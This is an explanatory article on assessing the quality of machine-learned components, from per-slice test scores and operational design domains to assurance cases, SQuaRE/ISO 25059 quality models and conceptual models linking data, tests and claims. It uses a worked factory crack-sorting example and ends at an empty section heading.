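# Quality assessment for machine learning: from test data to assurance arguments

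## Why test results alone do not justify deployment

Quality assessment for machine learning means finding out whether a machine-learned component is good enough for a particular use, and giving reasons for the answer that other people can check. Such a component is part of a larger system and learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Examples include the image recogniser in a driver-assistance system and the program that flags unusual card payments. Developers usually test a component on examples with known answers and count how often it is right. For many components, that count is nearly all the evidence anyone has. It does not justify deployment, because the people who decide whether to deploy the component need to know how it will behave on untested inputs.

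### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

In ordinary software, engineers start from a purpose, work out rules that serve it and write those rules as code. Fuyuki Ishikawa, a software engineering researcher at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, calls this deductive construction in an interview in NII Today's *New Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (2018). Machine learning is inductive, in that engineers supply many examples and a training algorithm adjusts the component until it roughly reproduces them. The resulting rules are stored in numerical parameters that people cannot read. Ishikawa says that although the engineers built the component, "they cannot say for sure what it can or cannot do" until they try it.

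A single test tells us less about a machine-learned component than about conventional software. If a payroll program pays time and a half for hours above 40, a tester who gets the right answer for 45 hours has good grounds to expect the right answer for 46, since the same code handles both. Kuwajima and Ishikawa (2019), in *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, trace this confidence to two properties of conventional software. It has a specification, so engineers can list its functions and test each one, and its behaviour within a function is stable, so each function can be treated as one unit. A machine-learned component lacks both properties. Its developers specify "detect pedestrians" through a large data set, which gives them one large, loosely defined function with no list of parts, and its output can change sharply between two inputs that look the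 same to a person. In a famous example from 2015, a program classified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after researchers added noise to it, though people still saw a panda.

The usual ways of telling whether a tester has done enough are also much less informative for machine learning. Ishikawa and Tokumoto (2019), in *機械学習応用システムのテストと検証*, a Japanese overview of testing and verification for machine learning, point out that a tester can easily reach 100% branch coverage (the share of a program's branches that the tests have run) on a neural network and learn little from it. Another common method is to feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes, but a neural network hardly ever crashes. It returns an answer, and checking that answer requires knowing the right one, which means paying people to label images one at a time. For some tasks, such as choosing a robot's next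 move, there may be no single right answer to compare with. Faults in the training data or the training code can also go unnoticed, because the resulting component may still score fairly well.

In a conventional project, a wrong output is a bug, and the client can demand that the supplier remove it. But almost no learned components reach 100% accuracy, and nobody can promise a component's accuracy before building it. The client and developer therefore have to agree on how much error to tolerate, often after a round of experiments.

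*Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf et al., 2019) examines whether engineers could prove that an experimental autonomous vehicle behaves well instead of sampling its behaviour. Researchers have mostly tried to prove pointwise robustness. A classifier *f* is robust at an input *x* if *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x*) for every input *y* in a chosen small neighbourhood of *x*. Such a proof covers infinitely many untested inputs. But the choice of neighbourhood is arbitrary and matches human perception poorly, and no one can list in advance all the inputs the vehicle will meet. Proofs of more general behaviour need a precise statement of what correct behaviour is, which engineers seldom have for perception tasks. Pointwise proofs therefore extend test results only to inputs close to the tested ones, and the vehicle's behaviour on other inputs remains unproven.

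### Data, slices and conditions of use

Suppose a factory wants to use a camera and a classifier to sort metal parts into sound and cracked. Inspectors label 6,000 photographs. Engineers train the classifier on 5,000 of them (the training data) and hold back the other 1,000 (the test data). They keep the two sets separate because a classifier can label its training photographs correctly and still fail on new ones. The ability to perform well on new data is called generalisation, and *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021) treats it as the central challenge in verifying a trained model.

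The classifier agrees with the inspectors on 970 of the 1,000 test examples, or 97%. The inspectors also recorded whether each part had a matte or polished finish. A recorded property such as finish is called an attribute, and examples that share an attribute value form a slice.

| Slice | Photographs | Sorted correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matte finish | 800 | 792 | 99% |
| Polished finish | 200 | 178 | 89% |
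| All test data | 1,000 | 970 | 97% |

The overall score hides a weakness on polished parts, perhaps because reflections look like cracks. The same problem occurs in real projects. *高信頼な機械学習応用システム*, a research poster by Ishikawa, Sugiyama and colleagues on reliable machine-learning systems, describes an image recogniser whose overall accuracy rose from 78% to 82% after its developers artificially enlarged the data. But when the researchers broke the results down by attributes such as "red car", they found that the weak areas had moved and increased in number.

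The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which a system is meant to work. For the factory, these might be matte or polished parts from this line, with the inspection lamp on and the belt at normal speed. Painted parts are outside the ODD, so the 97% does not apply to them. The operational profile is how often each kind of input occurs in actual use. If four parts in five are matte, as in the test data, the factory can expect about 97% correct. If a new customer orders polished parts and the mix becomes half and half, the expected figure falls to 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 89% = 94%, even if the accuracy within each slice holds. The share of missorted parts doubles, although the classifier and its test result have not changed.

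### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety engineers have long used assurance cases to set out the kind of reasons the factory needs. *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (Rushby, 2015) describes an assurance case as a claim that states the property in question, evidence about the system and its environment, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. An assurance case is called a safety case when its claim is that the system is acceptably safe. Modern safety cases grew out of practice in nuclear power, offshore oil and the process industries, well before anyone applied them to neural networks.

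Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, is one of the two common notations. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body, publishes its definition in *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). A diagram for the sorting machine needs six nodes of five kinds.

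The goal at the top is a rectangle containing the claim "Over the next six months the classifier will missort at most 5% of parts on this line." A context node beside it gives the operational design domain, since the claim means little until the reader knows which parts and which lighting it covers. The strategy below the goal is a parallelogram describing the reasoning, "Argue from accuracy on a sample of photographs from the line." The engineers attach an assumption to the strategy, an oval marked with an A that contains a statement they deliberately leave unsupported, "The mix of finishes will stay at four matte parts to one polished." A second goal, "The classifier sorts 97% of the test photographs correctly", sits under the strategy because the standard does not allow a strategy to link directly to evidence. The solution at the bottom is a circle that refers to an item of evidence, here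 the test report. Solid arrowheads run down the chain and mean "supported by", while hollow ones lead to the context and the assumption and mean "in the context of". GSN's sixth element, the justification, explains why a claim or a line of reasoning is acceptable.

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), the other common notation, has only three kinds of node. It uses claims in place of goals, arguments in place of strategies and evidence in place of solutions. It has no separate shapes for context and assumptions, so writers can put context in the claim, as NASA's guide to its CertWare tool does. They can attach an assumption to the argument as a side-claim, as *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) does.

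In the factory's diagram, the test report is almost enough to show that the lower goal is met. The step from there to the top goal depends on the strategy and the assumption, and nobody has yet offered evidence for either. The diagram makes this gap easy for a reviewer to see, which is the main reason to draw one. SCSC warns that using GSN does not in itself establish that an argument is true.

### From a score to a claim about use

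A score of 97% on the test set describes a model's performance on 1,000 photographs, and anyone with the files can check it. Deciding that the model is good enough for this use also requires a prediction about parts the factory has not made yet and a judgement about how many mistakes, and of which kind, are acceptable. The test result alone cannot justify that decision, which depends on further premises, each of which can be false.

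Some of these premises concern the data. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists*, require that developers did not use the test data while building the component, that the data represent the intended scope of use, and that the labels are correct. If the factory took all its test photographs on one sunny afternoon, or the inspectors missed the finest cracks, the score would still be 97%, but the people relying on it would be mistaken about how well the machine works. Other premises concern how the component is used. The 30 errors in the factory's test include both sound parts that went to scrap and cracked parts that went to a customer, and one kind of error may cost a thousand times as much as the other.

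Testing on more photographs from the same source gives a more precise estimate of accuracy on that source, but no information about accuracy under a new lamp or on a different supplier's steel. Running the component in real conditions gives stronger evidence because it includes the inputs that actually occur. *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (2023), which collects the experiences of more than 4,700 practitioners, reports that many of them see a need to test in production for this reason. They also find such testing very slow and know of no sure way to detect that a model is underperforming. For autonomous vehicles, Bloomfield and colleagues think evidence from trials and experience is unlikely to support a safety claim by itself, especially when someone may be attacking the system.

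How much assurance a component needs beyond test results depends on the harm its mistakes can do. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of a smart camera that occasionally takes a blurred picture, which its owner deletes. A decent test score is probably enough for that camera. A model that checks brake parts for cracks needs more, because nobody may notice a missed crack until the part fails.

### Where the approach came from

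Practitioners were complaining about the problem by the late 2010s. In June and July 2018, a Japanese special interest group on machine learning systems engineering, which Ishikawa had helped to launch, ran a survey through research societies, mailing lists and social media. Ishikawa and colleagues report 278 valid responses. On testing and quality assurance, Ishikawa and Tokumoto report that 40% of respondents chose the most drastic answer available, that existing ways of thinking would hardly work any more and fundamentally different ones were necessary. Kuwajima and Ishikawa give the figure as "more than 40%" and shorten the answer to say that existing approaches do not work.

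The shorter version is a little too strong. The questionnaire had a separate option for people who thought the old ideas still applied and only the tools were immature, so the 40% were judging the ideas. The respondents were also volunteers, mostly from research and software development, and only 2% worked in quality management or assurance. The result is good evidence of how unsettled developers felt in 2018, but weak evidence that the older methods had failed. One of those methods, the assurance case, has since become a standard proposal for machine learning.

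The older method had no way to tie its claims to data. Ishikawa took this up the same year in *Concepts in Quality Assessment for Machine Learning* (2018), which proposes concepts for recording what developers have tried and how it supports an argument. The University of York later published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building the safety case itself. The vocabulary may not be widely known. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) reports a survey of 22 people from August and September 2025, in which a little over half either did not know about quality attributes (named aspects of quality, such as robustness) or had only read about them. A sample this small is only weak evidence.

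Justifying deployment starts with deciding what quality means for the component and modelling how data, tests and claims depend on one another. The developers then build and check the test data, work out what the scores imply for performance in use, and assemble the assurance argument. Reviewers then look for weak points in the argument, and operators keep it up to date as conditions change.

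## Deciding what quality means for the component

The top claim in the factory's diagram, that the classifier will missort at most 5% of parts, treats all errors alike, while the factory cares mostly about cracked parts reaching customers. If one part in a hundred is cracked, a classifier that passes every part missorts only 1% of them, so it meets the claim without finding a single crack. More testing would not fix this flaw. Before anyone collects test data, the people responsible for the component have to decide which properties its use requires, how to measure each one and what value is good enough.

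### From a quality model to a formula

Most engineers start from the ISO/IEC 25000 series, a family of software standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The series, also called SQuaRE (Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation), arranges quality as a tree. Quality models are at the top, each taking one point of view. Product quality concerns the system as built, and quality in use concerns what happens when people use it. Other models cover data and IT services. Each model divides into characteristics, and most characteristics divide into sub-characteristics, which have quality measures written as formulas.

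Kuwajima and Ishikawa follow one branch to the end. Product quality includes reliability, reliability includes maturity (the 2023 revision has "faultlessness" instead), and one measure of maturity is the mean time between failures:

MTBF = operation time ÷ number of failures that occurred

A sorting machine that runs for 600 hours and breaks down three times has a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 200 hours. That figure counts only breakdowns, and someone has to decide whether missorted parts are failures too. If the belt carries ten parts a minute and the classifier missorts 3% of them, counting every missort reduces the MTBF to a little over three minutes. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) also point out, in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, that rare inputs that cause failures may never turn up during the observation period, which would make the failure count too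 low.

### Why counting functions breaks down

Many SQuaRE measures count successes. Functional completeness, for instance, depends on the number of functions missing divided by the number specified. If a payroll program's specification lists 40 functions and the program lacks two, the missing share is 5%. Kuwajima and Ishikawa tried to apply this ratio to a learned component, taking "specified" to mean the functions that developers had included in the data and "missing" to mean those that training had failed to produce. But the data specify only one large function. With a denominator of one, the missing share can only be 0% or 100%, and neither is useful to a buyer.

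Their first repair splits the function by splitting the data. A pedestrian detector becomes a set of smaller functions, one for each combination of pedestrian type and weather, and the developers evaluate each partition separately. People who know the application have to choose the split. The factory's earlier results split into two functions, matte and polished. If the required accuracy is 95%, the matte function is present at 99% and the polished function is missing at 89%, so half the functions are missing.

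The ratio of missing functions to total functions is more informative than an overall score of 97%, but it is easy to manipulate. If the engineers divide the matte parts into four colours and all four pass, the ratio drops to one in five, although the classifier has not changed. The ratio also gives every partition equal weight, however common or dangerous its contents. Developers should therefore define the partitions before they see any results, and report each partition's result alongside the ratio.

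The second repair ties each measure to a particular data set. Training data contain the functions in the design specification, test data contain those in the requirements specification, and operational data show what users attempt. A quality-in-use measure such as "tasks completed" therefore needs operational data, and a test score cannot replace it.

The third repair is to report uncertainty, since a learned component can succeed on one polished part and fail on the next. Kuwajima and Ishikawa propose adding indices such as bias and variance to each measure, and Kuwajima and colleagues suggest repeating trials with slightly altered inputs. (Statistical intervals for test scores come later.)

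To assess how much of SQuaRE needs repair, Kuwajima and colleagues checked 366 elements of its formulas against four traits of learned models: no requirements specification, no design specification, poor robustness and poor transparency. Only 20 of the 1,464 combinations caused a problem, but these include both elements of the formula for functional correctness, 1 − *A*/*B*, where *A* is the number of incorrect functions and *B* is the number considered. The count also involves judgement. It treats functional completeness as unaffected, although Kuwajima and Ishikawa chose that sub-characteristic as their main example of a measure that fails.

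### Test data as the requirements specification

If a learned component has no written specification, perhaps the test data can serve as one. Developers usually gather whatever data they can and divide it into training and test sets. The two sets then resemble each other, but nobody knows how closely either resembles the inputs in use. Kuwajima and colleagues propose that the client and developer first agree on the conditions of use, how often each occurs and what performance each requires. Both parties then collect test data that matches those conditions and frequencies, and the developer designs the training data to meet the performance requirements.

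Their example is a recogniser for pedestrians and vehicles. The specification allots 40% of the test data to fine days, 30% to fine nights, 20% to rainy days and 10% to rainy nights. The component must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles by day, and 85% of each by night. The daytime target is higher for pedestrians because they matter more in a busy daytime street. If pedestrians appear in the four conditions in the same proportions as the test data, the overall requirement for pedestrians is 88% (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 85%).

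Under the proposal, the factory's specification would have set a ratio of four matte parts to one polished and a required detection rate for each finish. Acceptance testing would then have revealed the weakness on polished parts, and the specification would have shown that the new customer's order fell outside the agreement.

It does not give the factory a complete specification, though. A table of conditions includes only the attributes that somebody thought of, and Kuwajima and colleagues acknowledge that no established method defines when test data are complete. They also accept that test data cannot measure some properties, such as robustness, so developers need separate checks. If photographs are sampled in proportion to use, a condition that occurs once in a thousand parts will supply only about one photograph in a test set of 1,000. And if the developer receives the photographs themselves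 as the specification, it can tune the classifier to them, which destroys their value as a test. It is safer to treat the table of conditions, shares and required rates as the specification, and the photographs as a sample for checking it, which the developer should not see.

### What ISO/IEC 25059 adds

ISO/IEC 25059, whose first edition ISO (2023) published in June of that year, extends SQuaRE to AI systems. It adds five sub-characteristics to the product quality model:

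- User controllability is the degree to which a user can intervene in the system's functioning in time.
- Functional adaptability is the degree to which the system can learn from data or from its earlier actions and use what it learns in later predictions.
- Robustness is the degree to which it keeps up its performance "under any circumstances".
- Transparency is the degree to which the right people receive appropriate information about the system.
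- Intervenability is the degree to which an operator can step in to prevent harm.

The quality-in-use model also gains transparency and societal and ethical risk mitigation. Some of the added characteristics must be defined more precisely before anyone can test them. No component performs equally well under all circumstances, so a robustness requirement has to specify the circumstances it covers, and the natural source for these is the operational design domain.

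The change to functional correctness is small. The definition is still the degree to which a system "provides the correct results with the needed degree of precision", but a new note adds that AI systems do not usually achieve this in all observed circumstances. According to the draft that ISO (2022) circulated before publication, users should expect a certain error rate, and so should measure correctness and incorrectness carefully. The draft's clause does not set an acceptable rate, and it contains none of Kuwajima and Ishikawa's three repairs.

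A second edition is being prepared. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), the European version of the draft, adds a quality model for AI services and makes environmental sustainability a sub-characteristic of performance efficiency. National bodies voted on the draft from December 18, 2025 to March 12, 2026. ISO's catalogue lists it as a draft standard whose vote has closed, but arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a page on a software-quality website, describes it as a final draft, the next stage. CEN gives July 2027 as the publication date. The 2023 edition remains current until the new one is published.

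The companion document on measurement is further behind. ISO/IEC TS 25058 (ISO, 2024), published in January of that year, gives guidance on evaluating AI systems with a quality model. ISO has registered a second edition as a new project, and a working group has prepared a draft. The new edition is to contain quality measures for the characteristics in 25059. For now, anyone who adopts those characteristics has to find or invent many of the formulas for measuring them.

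### Starting from a case or from the use

*Construction of a quality model for machine learning systems*, by Siebert, Joeckel and colleagues (2021), starts from an industrial case. Fujitsu's accounting centre sorts purchase order requests into three categories. Human operators used to do this, but a learned classifier now does it, with a monitoring system and a set of expert rules to catch its mistakes. The company wanted to save time and money with accuracy comparable to the operators'.

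Siebert and colleagues insist on saying what each quality is a quality of. They call the thing an entity, and pair it with a property, a measure and an evaluation rule. "Completeness" alone is vague, but "completeness of the development data, measured by the number of missing values" is something an engineer can check. To find the entities they look beyond the trained model to the data, the surrounding system, the infrastructure and the environment. One of their illustrative rules requires a classification model to have an F-score of at least 95%. (The F-score combines the share of the model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.)

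Fujitsu Laboratories then asked practitioners about the results. Of 34 proposed measures, they already used 45% and wanted to use another 28%. They ruled out 15% because of technical difficulty or cost and saw no need for 10%. This suggests the list is realistic, but only six people answered each set of questions, and the company that supplied the case also ran the check.

Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research body, publishes a *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* that starts from the component's use and works down. The latest edition, the fourth, is dated December 2023 and exists only in Japanese. AIST's English *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023) is a translation of the third. In May 2026, the *Data quality management guidebook* (2026) from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) still devoted an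 appendix to the fourth edition.

The guideline divides quality into three layers. Quality in use is what the whole system should deliver, for example a car that does not hit obstacles. External quality is what the system needs from its learned component. For the car, this means recognizing objects correctly in all expected weather and at all expected times of day. The five external qualities are risk avoidance, AI performance, fairness, privacy and AI security. Internal quality belongs to the component and to the data and work that produced it, and developers can measure it or build it in. The fourth edition names 14 internal qualities in five groups.

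| Group | Internal qualities |
|---|---|
| Problem and data design | Sufficient analysis of the problem's structure; sufficient analysis of the problem domain; sufficient data design |
| Data sets | Coverage; uniformity; validity of individual data; validity of the data set for each external quality |
| Trained model | Correctness; stability; validity of the model for each external quality |
| Software | Reliability of the programs; other aspects of program reliability |
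| Operation | Continuous monitoring and recording; upkeep of quality in operation |

SQuaRE and the AIST guideline differ on measurement. SQuaRE is supposed to break each quality down until a formula can measure it. AIST's committee thinks that an external quality such as risk avoidance may have no single number, so developers set a level for it and then meet targets for the internal qualities. This suits risks that a test score captures badly, but it requires a longer argument, because someone must explain why good coverage and a stable model together produce a component that avoids the risk. A buyer can check the results of Siebert and colleagues' method more easily, but the method can miss anything the original case did not contain. A team with a new application could reasonably use the guideline to find out what matters, 25059 to look for omissions, and the entity-and-measure form to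 write the answers down.

### Four requirements for the sorting machine

Suppose the factory's line sorts 100,000 parts a month, of which about 1,000 are cracked. The customer will accept at most 50 cracked parts a month, so the classifier may miss 50 cracks in 1,000, or 5%. Each sound part that goes to scrap costs €5, and the factory can afford to lose about €10,000 a month on them. The classifier may therefore wrongly reject 2,000 of the 99,000 sound parts, or about 2%.

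The other requirements come from the conditions on the line. The inspection lamp loses up to a fifth of its brightness before the staff replace it. A part reaches the sorting arm 300 milliseconds after the camera photographs it. Parts without an answer by then go to an inspector who has time for 100 extra parts a month. Sorted parts wait in a tray for 60 seconds before packing, and anyone who notices a fault during that time can hold them back.

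| Characteristic | Measure | Data source | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | Share of cracked parts passed; share of sound parts scrapped | Test data, separately for each finish | At most 5%; at most 2% |
| Robustness | The same two shares with the lamp at 80% brightness | The test parts, photographed again under a dimmed lamp | At most 5%; at most 2% |
| Time behaviour | Share of answers within 300 milliseconds | Timing runs on the line's own computer | At least 99.9% |
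| User controllability | Longest time from an alarm to a held tray | Drills during trial operation | At most 60 seconds |

The limits apply to each finish separately because the mix of finishes may change. If the classifier misses at most 5% of cracks on matte parts and at most 5% on polished ones, it misses at most 5% on any mixture of the two. The robustness limits are no looser than the ordinary ones, since the customer's limit stays at 50 when the lamp is old. The classifier that passes every part now fails the limits because it misses all the cracks.

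### When characteristics conflict

Meeting one of the two limits on functional correctness makes the other harder to meet. The classifier usually gives each part a score, and the engineers choose the score above which a part counts as cracked. Lowering this cut-off catches more cracks but also scraps more sound parts. Suppose one setting misses 4% of cracks and scraps 3% of sound parts, while another misses 6% and scraps 1.5%. If no setting in between meets both limits, the factory needs a better classifier, a larger scrap budget or a person to check the doubtful parts, and it should not quietly relax whichever limit is easier to change.

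Siebert and colleagues use two decision trees, models that classify by applying a series of tests, to show how quality characteristics can conflict. They require an F-score of at least 95% for correctness, and a tree with at most 20 nodes and a depth of at most five so that people can follow it. The first tree scores 95% with 20 nodes and a depth of three. The second scores 97%, but it has 300 nodes and a depth of ten. A team that looked only at correctness would choose the second tree, which fails the size requirement. If the thresholds are written down, the team should choose the first, and anyone who prefers the second has to argue openly for changing them.

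AIST's fourth edition normally puts demands from society, such as safety, fairness and privacy, before business demands, so developers may have to accept lower AI performance than the technology allows, provided it still meets the business minimum. This order does not settle every case, because social demands can conflict with each other. For example, some methods of protecting privacy during training can reduce fairness as well as performance. Equal treatment does not always help either. If a damage detector becomes better at finding one type of damage, developers should not make it worse at that type to match the others.

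### How much is enough

All these lists can be criticised for naming qualities without saying how much of each is enough. A developer can write a sentence about every characteristic in 25059 and still have no reason to think the component is fit for use. The criticism is largely right about 25059, whose stated purposes are to supply consistent terms and a list for checking that requirements are complete. The measures planned for 25058 will help with formulas, but formulas don't include thresholds. A general standard could hardly supply them, since a 5% miss rate may be fine for shelf brackets but intolerable for brake parts.

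AIST's guideline goes further than the others and grades risk avoidance on seven levels, from 0 to 4 with two fractional steps, according to how bad the harm could be and whether a person can prevent it. For economic harm that is concrete and too large to ignore, the level is 2 if nobody can step in, 1 if someone monitors the system and can intervene, and 0.2 if a person must always confirm the result. A factory whose classifier cannot reach level 2 can therefore add human monitoring or confirmation instead of improving the classifier. Where a mistake could kill someone, the guideline refers developers to IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. It sets no criteria for learned components at levels 3 and 4, and advises redesigning the whole system so that less depends on the component.

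Levels determine how much care a component needs, but the people who bear the consequences must still decide what miss rate is acceptable. For example, AI performance is at the top level when a contract makes an accuracy figure a condition of acceptance, but the parties still have to choose the figure. They can derive it from costs and a customer's limit, as in the factory, or from how well people do the same job, as Fujitsu did. Either way, the figure depends on facts that can change. If a poor batch of steel doubles the share of cracked parts to 2% and the classifier still misses 5% of cracks, the customer will receive 100 cracked parts a month, twice the agreed limit. The factory should therefore record the crack rate, the monthly volume and the customer's limit beside the threshold, so that whoever notices a change in one of them knows to recalculate the threshold.

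## A conceptual model that connects data, tests and claims

When the factory writes the crack rate beside its threshold, it links a number to a fact it depends on. A quality assessment contains hundreds of such links. A claim about misty roads depends on a test score, the score depends on a set of images, and the choice of images depends on someone's judgment that they show mist. If these links exist only in file names and people's memories, nobody can tell which claims to re-examine when a fact turns out to be wrong.

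Conceptual modelling is a way to record the links between data, tests and claims. Maass and Storey (2021), in *Pairing Conceptual Modeling with Machine Learning*, adopt an older definition of it as formally describing part of the physical and social world so that people can understand and discuss it. A conceptual model specifies which kinds of things a domain contains, what properties they have and how they relate, and it omits whatever does not matter for the purpose. A library's model might have books, copies and borrowers, with the rule that at most one borrower has a given copy at a time. Software can then search the library's records for any copy that two people appear to have at once. In quality assessment, the model covers test examples, attributes, scores and claims, and software can search the records for gaps in the case for deployment. Siebert and colleagues attach each quality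 to a named thing, and a conceptual model also connects those things to one another.

Database designers have long drawn a conceptual model first and built the tables from it. Maass and Storey point out that the connection between conceptual modeling and development is less obvious in machine learning, where developers can build a system without describing its domain.

### Ishikawa's framework

Ishikawa's *Concepts in Quality Assessment for Machine Learning*, from a 2018 conference on conceptual modelling, presents the MLQ framework. The framework provides concepts for describing the activities and evidence in an assessment, and for building arguments from them. It applies both to learned components and to the systems that contain them.

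The 2019 poster by Ishikawa and colleagues on reliable machine-learning systems cites the paper and gives a small example. An image from a car's camera, carCameraImg1, has two attributes, each with a type and a value. These are "situation = sunrise" and "weatherCondition = cloudy". The data set, imgSet1, has the property "#misty = 2000", which presumably means it contains 2,000 misty images. The example also lists a weather report as the method used to assign the attributes, and gives the confidence as "middle". Developers can compare such descriptions with a specification of the data, and repeat the comparison when something changes.

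The method and the confidence matter because an attribute can be wrong. A weather report covers a district for an hour or more, so it may not match the conditions on one stretch of road at the moment the camera photographed it. Suppose the component has to detect the pedestrian in 85% of misty images, and it does so in 86% of the 2,000 images labelled misty from the report. Someone then looks at 100 of these images and finds mist in only 80. If the component detects 98% of the pedestrians in the clear images, its rate on the truly misty ones must be about 83%, because 0.8 × 83% + 0.2 × 98% = 86%. The component therefore fails a requirement that it seemed to meet, even though all its answers were scored correctly.

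If the record had contained only "misty", nobody would have had much reason to look at those 100 images. The entry "weather report, middle" suggests where to check first. It cannot replace the check, because "middle" is a grade, not a probability, and cannot be used in the calculation.

### Extending the example to claims

The poster's example describes only data. The extension below is an illustration and not part of Ishikawa's framework. It adds requirements, test results, claims and assumptions. All its numbers are invented except the 2,000 misty images.

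| Relation | How many |
|---|---|
| A data set contains images | At least one image per set; an image can be in several sets |
| An image has attributes | Any number per image; each attribute entry describes one image |
| An attribute entry has a type, a value, an attribution method and a confidence | Exactly one of each |
| A requirement has a condition, a detection rate and a minimum number of images | Exactly one of each |
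| A test result gives the detection rate for a condition in a data set | One condition and one data set per result |
| A claim states that the component meets a requirement | At most one requirement per claim; at least one claim per requirement |
| A claim rests on test results or on other claims | Any number, including none |
| A claim depends on assumptions | Any number; several claims can share an assumption |

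The right-hand column contains the multiplicities, which limit how many things of one kind can link to a thing of another kind. Software can enforce these limits. Because an attribute entry needs exactly one method, nobody can enter "misty" without recording how they know. An image can still have two weather entries, one from the report and one from a person who looked, and software can list the images whose entries differ.

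The model deliberately allows claims that have no supporting evidence, because assessors usually write down what they need to show before they run the tests. If the software required a result for every claim, people would be tempted to attach whatever result was available, which would hide the missing evidence.

Suppose imgSet1 contains 20,000 images, each with one pedestrian, and that there are four requirements. An image can count towards more than one condition.

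| Condition | Images required | Images recorded | Attribution method | Required detection rate | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy | 1,000 | 6,000 | Weather report | 90% | 94% |
| Misty | 1,000 | 2,000 | Weather report | 85% | 86% |
| Sunrise | 1,000 | 400 | Camera clock | 85% | 91% |
| Night | 1,000 | 3,000 | Camera clock | 85% | None |

Each row has a claim that the component meets the requirement. These four claims support an overall claim that the component detects pedestrians well enough on its route. All five depend on the assumption that the cars in service will carry the same camera as the test cars.

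### Three queries

Software finds claims without evidence by listing every claim that rests on no test result and no other claim. Here it lists the claim about night, because nobody has run the component on the 3,000 night images. The overall claim is not on the list because it rests on four other claims, but it lacks adequate support while one of those four has no evidence. A second pass finds it by following the links upwards from the night claim.

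The query for conditions with too few examples compares two numbers for each requirement:

images that have every attribute value in the condition < minimum number of images

The query returns sunrise, which has only 400 of the required 1,000 images. Someone who saw only the scores would probably not have questioned sunrise, since its 91% is well above the target. The query can also check combinations of attributes. If a requirement covered misty sunrises, it would count only the images with both attributes, and might find a few dozen even though there are plenty of images with mist. People choose the minimum by judging how precise a score the claim needs.

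The last query starts from the weather report, which the check of 100 images has shown to be unreliable. Software collects the conditions whose attributes came from the report, then the test results for those conditions, then the claims that rest on those results, and any claims above them. It returns the claims about cloud and mist and the overall claim. The sunrise and night claims are unaffected, because the attributes behind them came from the camera's clock.

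A claim on this list may still be true. The cloudy claim has four points to spare and may well hold when checked, while the misty claim probably will not. The team also learns what to do next. If a fifth of the images in the misty slice are clear, about 1,600 are truly misty, which is still above the minimum, so the team needs to retag the images and recalculate the score but does not need to collect more.

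### Attributes that nobody recorded

The three queries search only the information people have entered. For example, a component may miss pedestrians on wet mornings because low sun on a wet road dazzles the camera. If no attribute records wet roads, the queries can find no gaps, and that result may reassure people more than it should.

Deriving the attributes from hazards makes such omissions less likely. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) do this for a self-parking car. They start with a hazard, such as failing to detect an object, list the events that lead to it or follow from it, and identify the measurable conditions that affect each event. For detection, they identify rain, fog, snow, lighting and the angle of the sun. For braking, they identify wet, snow-covered and gravel surfaces,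 which someone thinking only about images might have forgotten.

Many of the conditions also have numerical limits. Fog of severity four, for example, means visibility of at least 60 but less than 244 metres. Two people with the same visibility reading would assign the same severity, but they might well disagree about whether the weather was "misty".

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance store all this in an ontology, a conceptual model in a formal language that software can reason with. It connects the top goal of a GSN safety argument to a hazardous event, events to operating conditions, and goals to evidence. A search can therefore start from a band of fog and find the goal it threatens. The ontology also connects the argument to a model that calculates confidence from the current conditions, with experts supplying the initial probabilities. The method is so far a proof of concept.

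Their measure of scenario coverage divides the number of times the relevant scenarios occur by the total number of samples, so 2,000 misty images out of 20,000 and two out of 20 both score 10%. A minimum count, as in the query for sunrise, would distinguish the two cases.

A harder objection is that a network may rely on features that nobody has named. Suppose the factory's inspectors had chalked a ring around each crack before taking the photographs. The classifier could learn to detect the chalk rather than the crack. It would score well on both matte and polished parts but fail on the production line, where nobody chalks the parts. No query on finish or lighting would reveal the problem.

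In 2019, Ishikawa and colleagues described work in progress to address this kind of gap by combining tests that matter because of the requirements with tests that matter because of what "the AI is looking at". If an analysis tool showed that the classifier was responding to chalk, the team could add "chalk mark" as an attribute, and the ordinary queries would then apply to it. This only works for features that people can recognise, and a network may respond to a faint pattern of pixels that no inspector could tag. The conceptual model helps little in such cases, and an assessor would need other evidence, such as a trial on the line.

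Maass and Storey expect conceptual modelling and machine learning to correct each other. A conceptual model can have a descriptive role, in which data scientists read it to understand the domain, or a computational role, in which software uses it directly, for instance to reject any image tagged as both sunrise and night. Patterns that a learned model finds can also show people that their conceptual model needs revising. If the two models disagree, either could be wrong.

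The parking study shows why a person has to look at the disagreement. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance fit decision trees to simulation runs to refine the limits of the operational design domain. Two of the resulting rules cover the same ranges of lighting, fog and sun angle. One excludes every speed above 43.79 km/h, while the other admits speeds above 56.64 km/h if the rain figure is at most 1.84. As printed, the rules contradict each other at 60 km/h in light rain, and it is odd that driving faster would bring the car back inside its safe limits. Software can detect the contradiction, but an engineer has to find out whether it comes from the simulator, the tree or the way somebody wrote out the rules.

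### Standard formats for the argument

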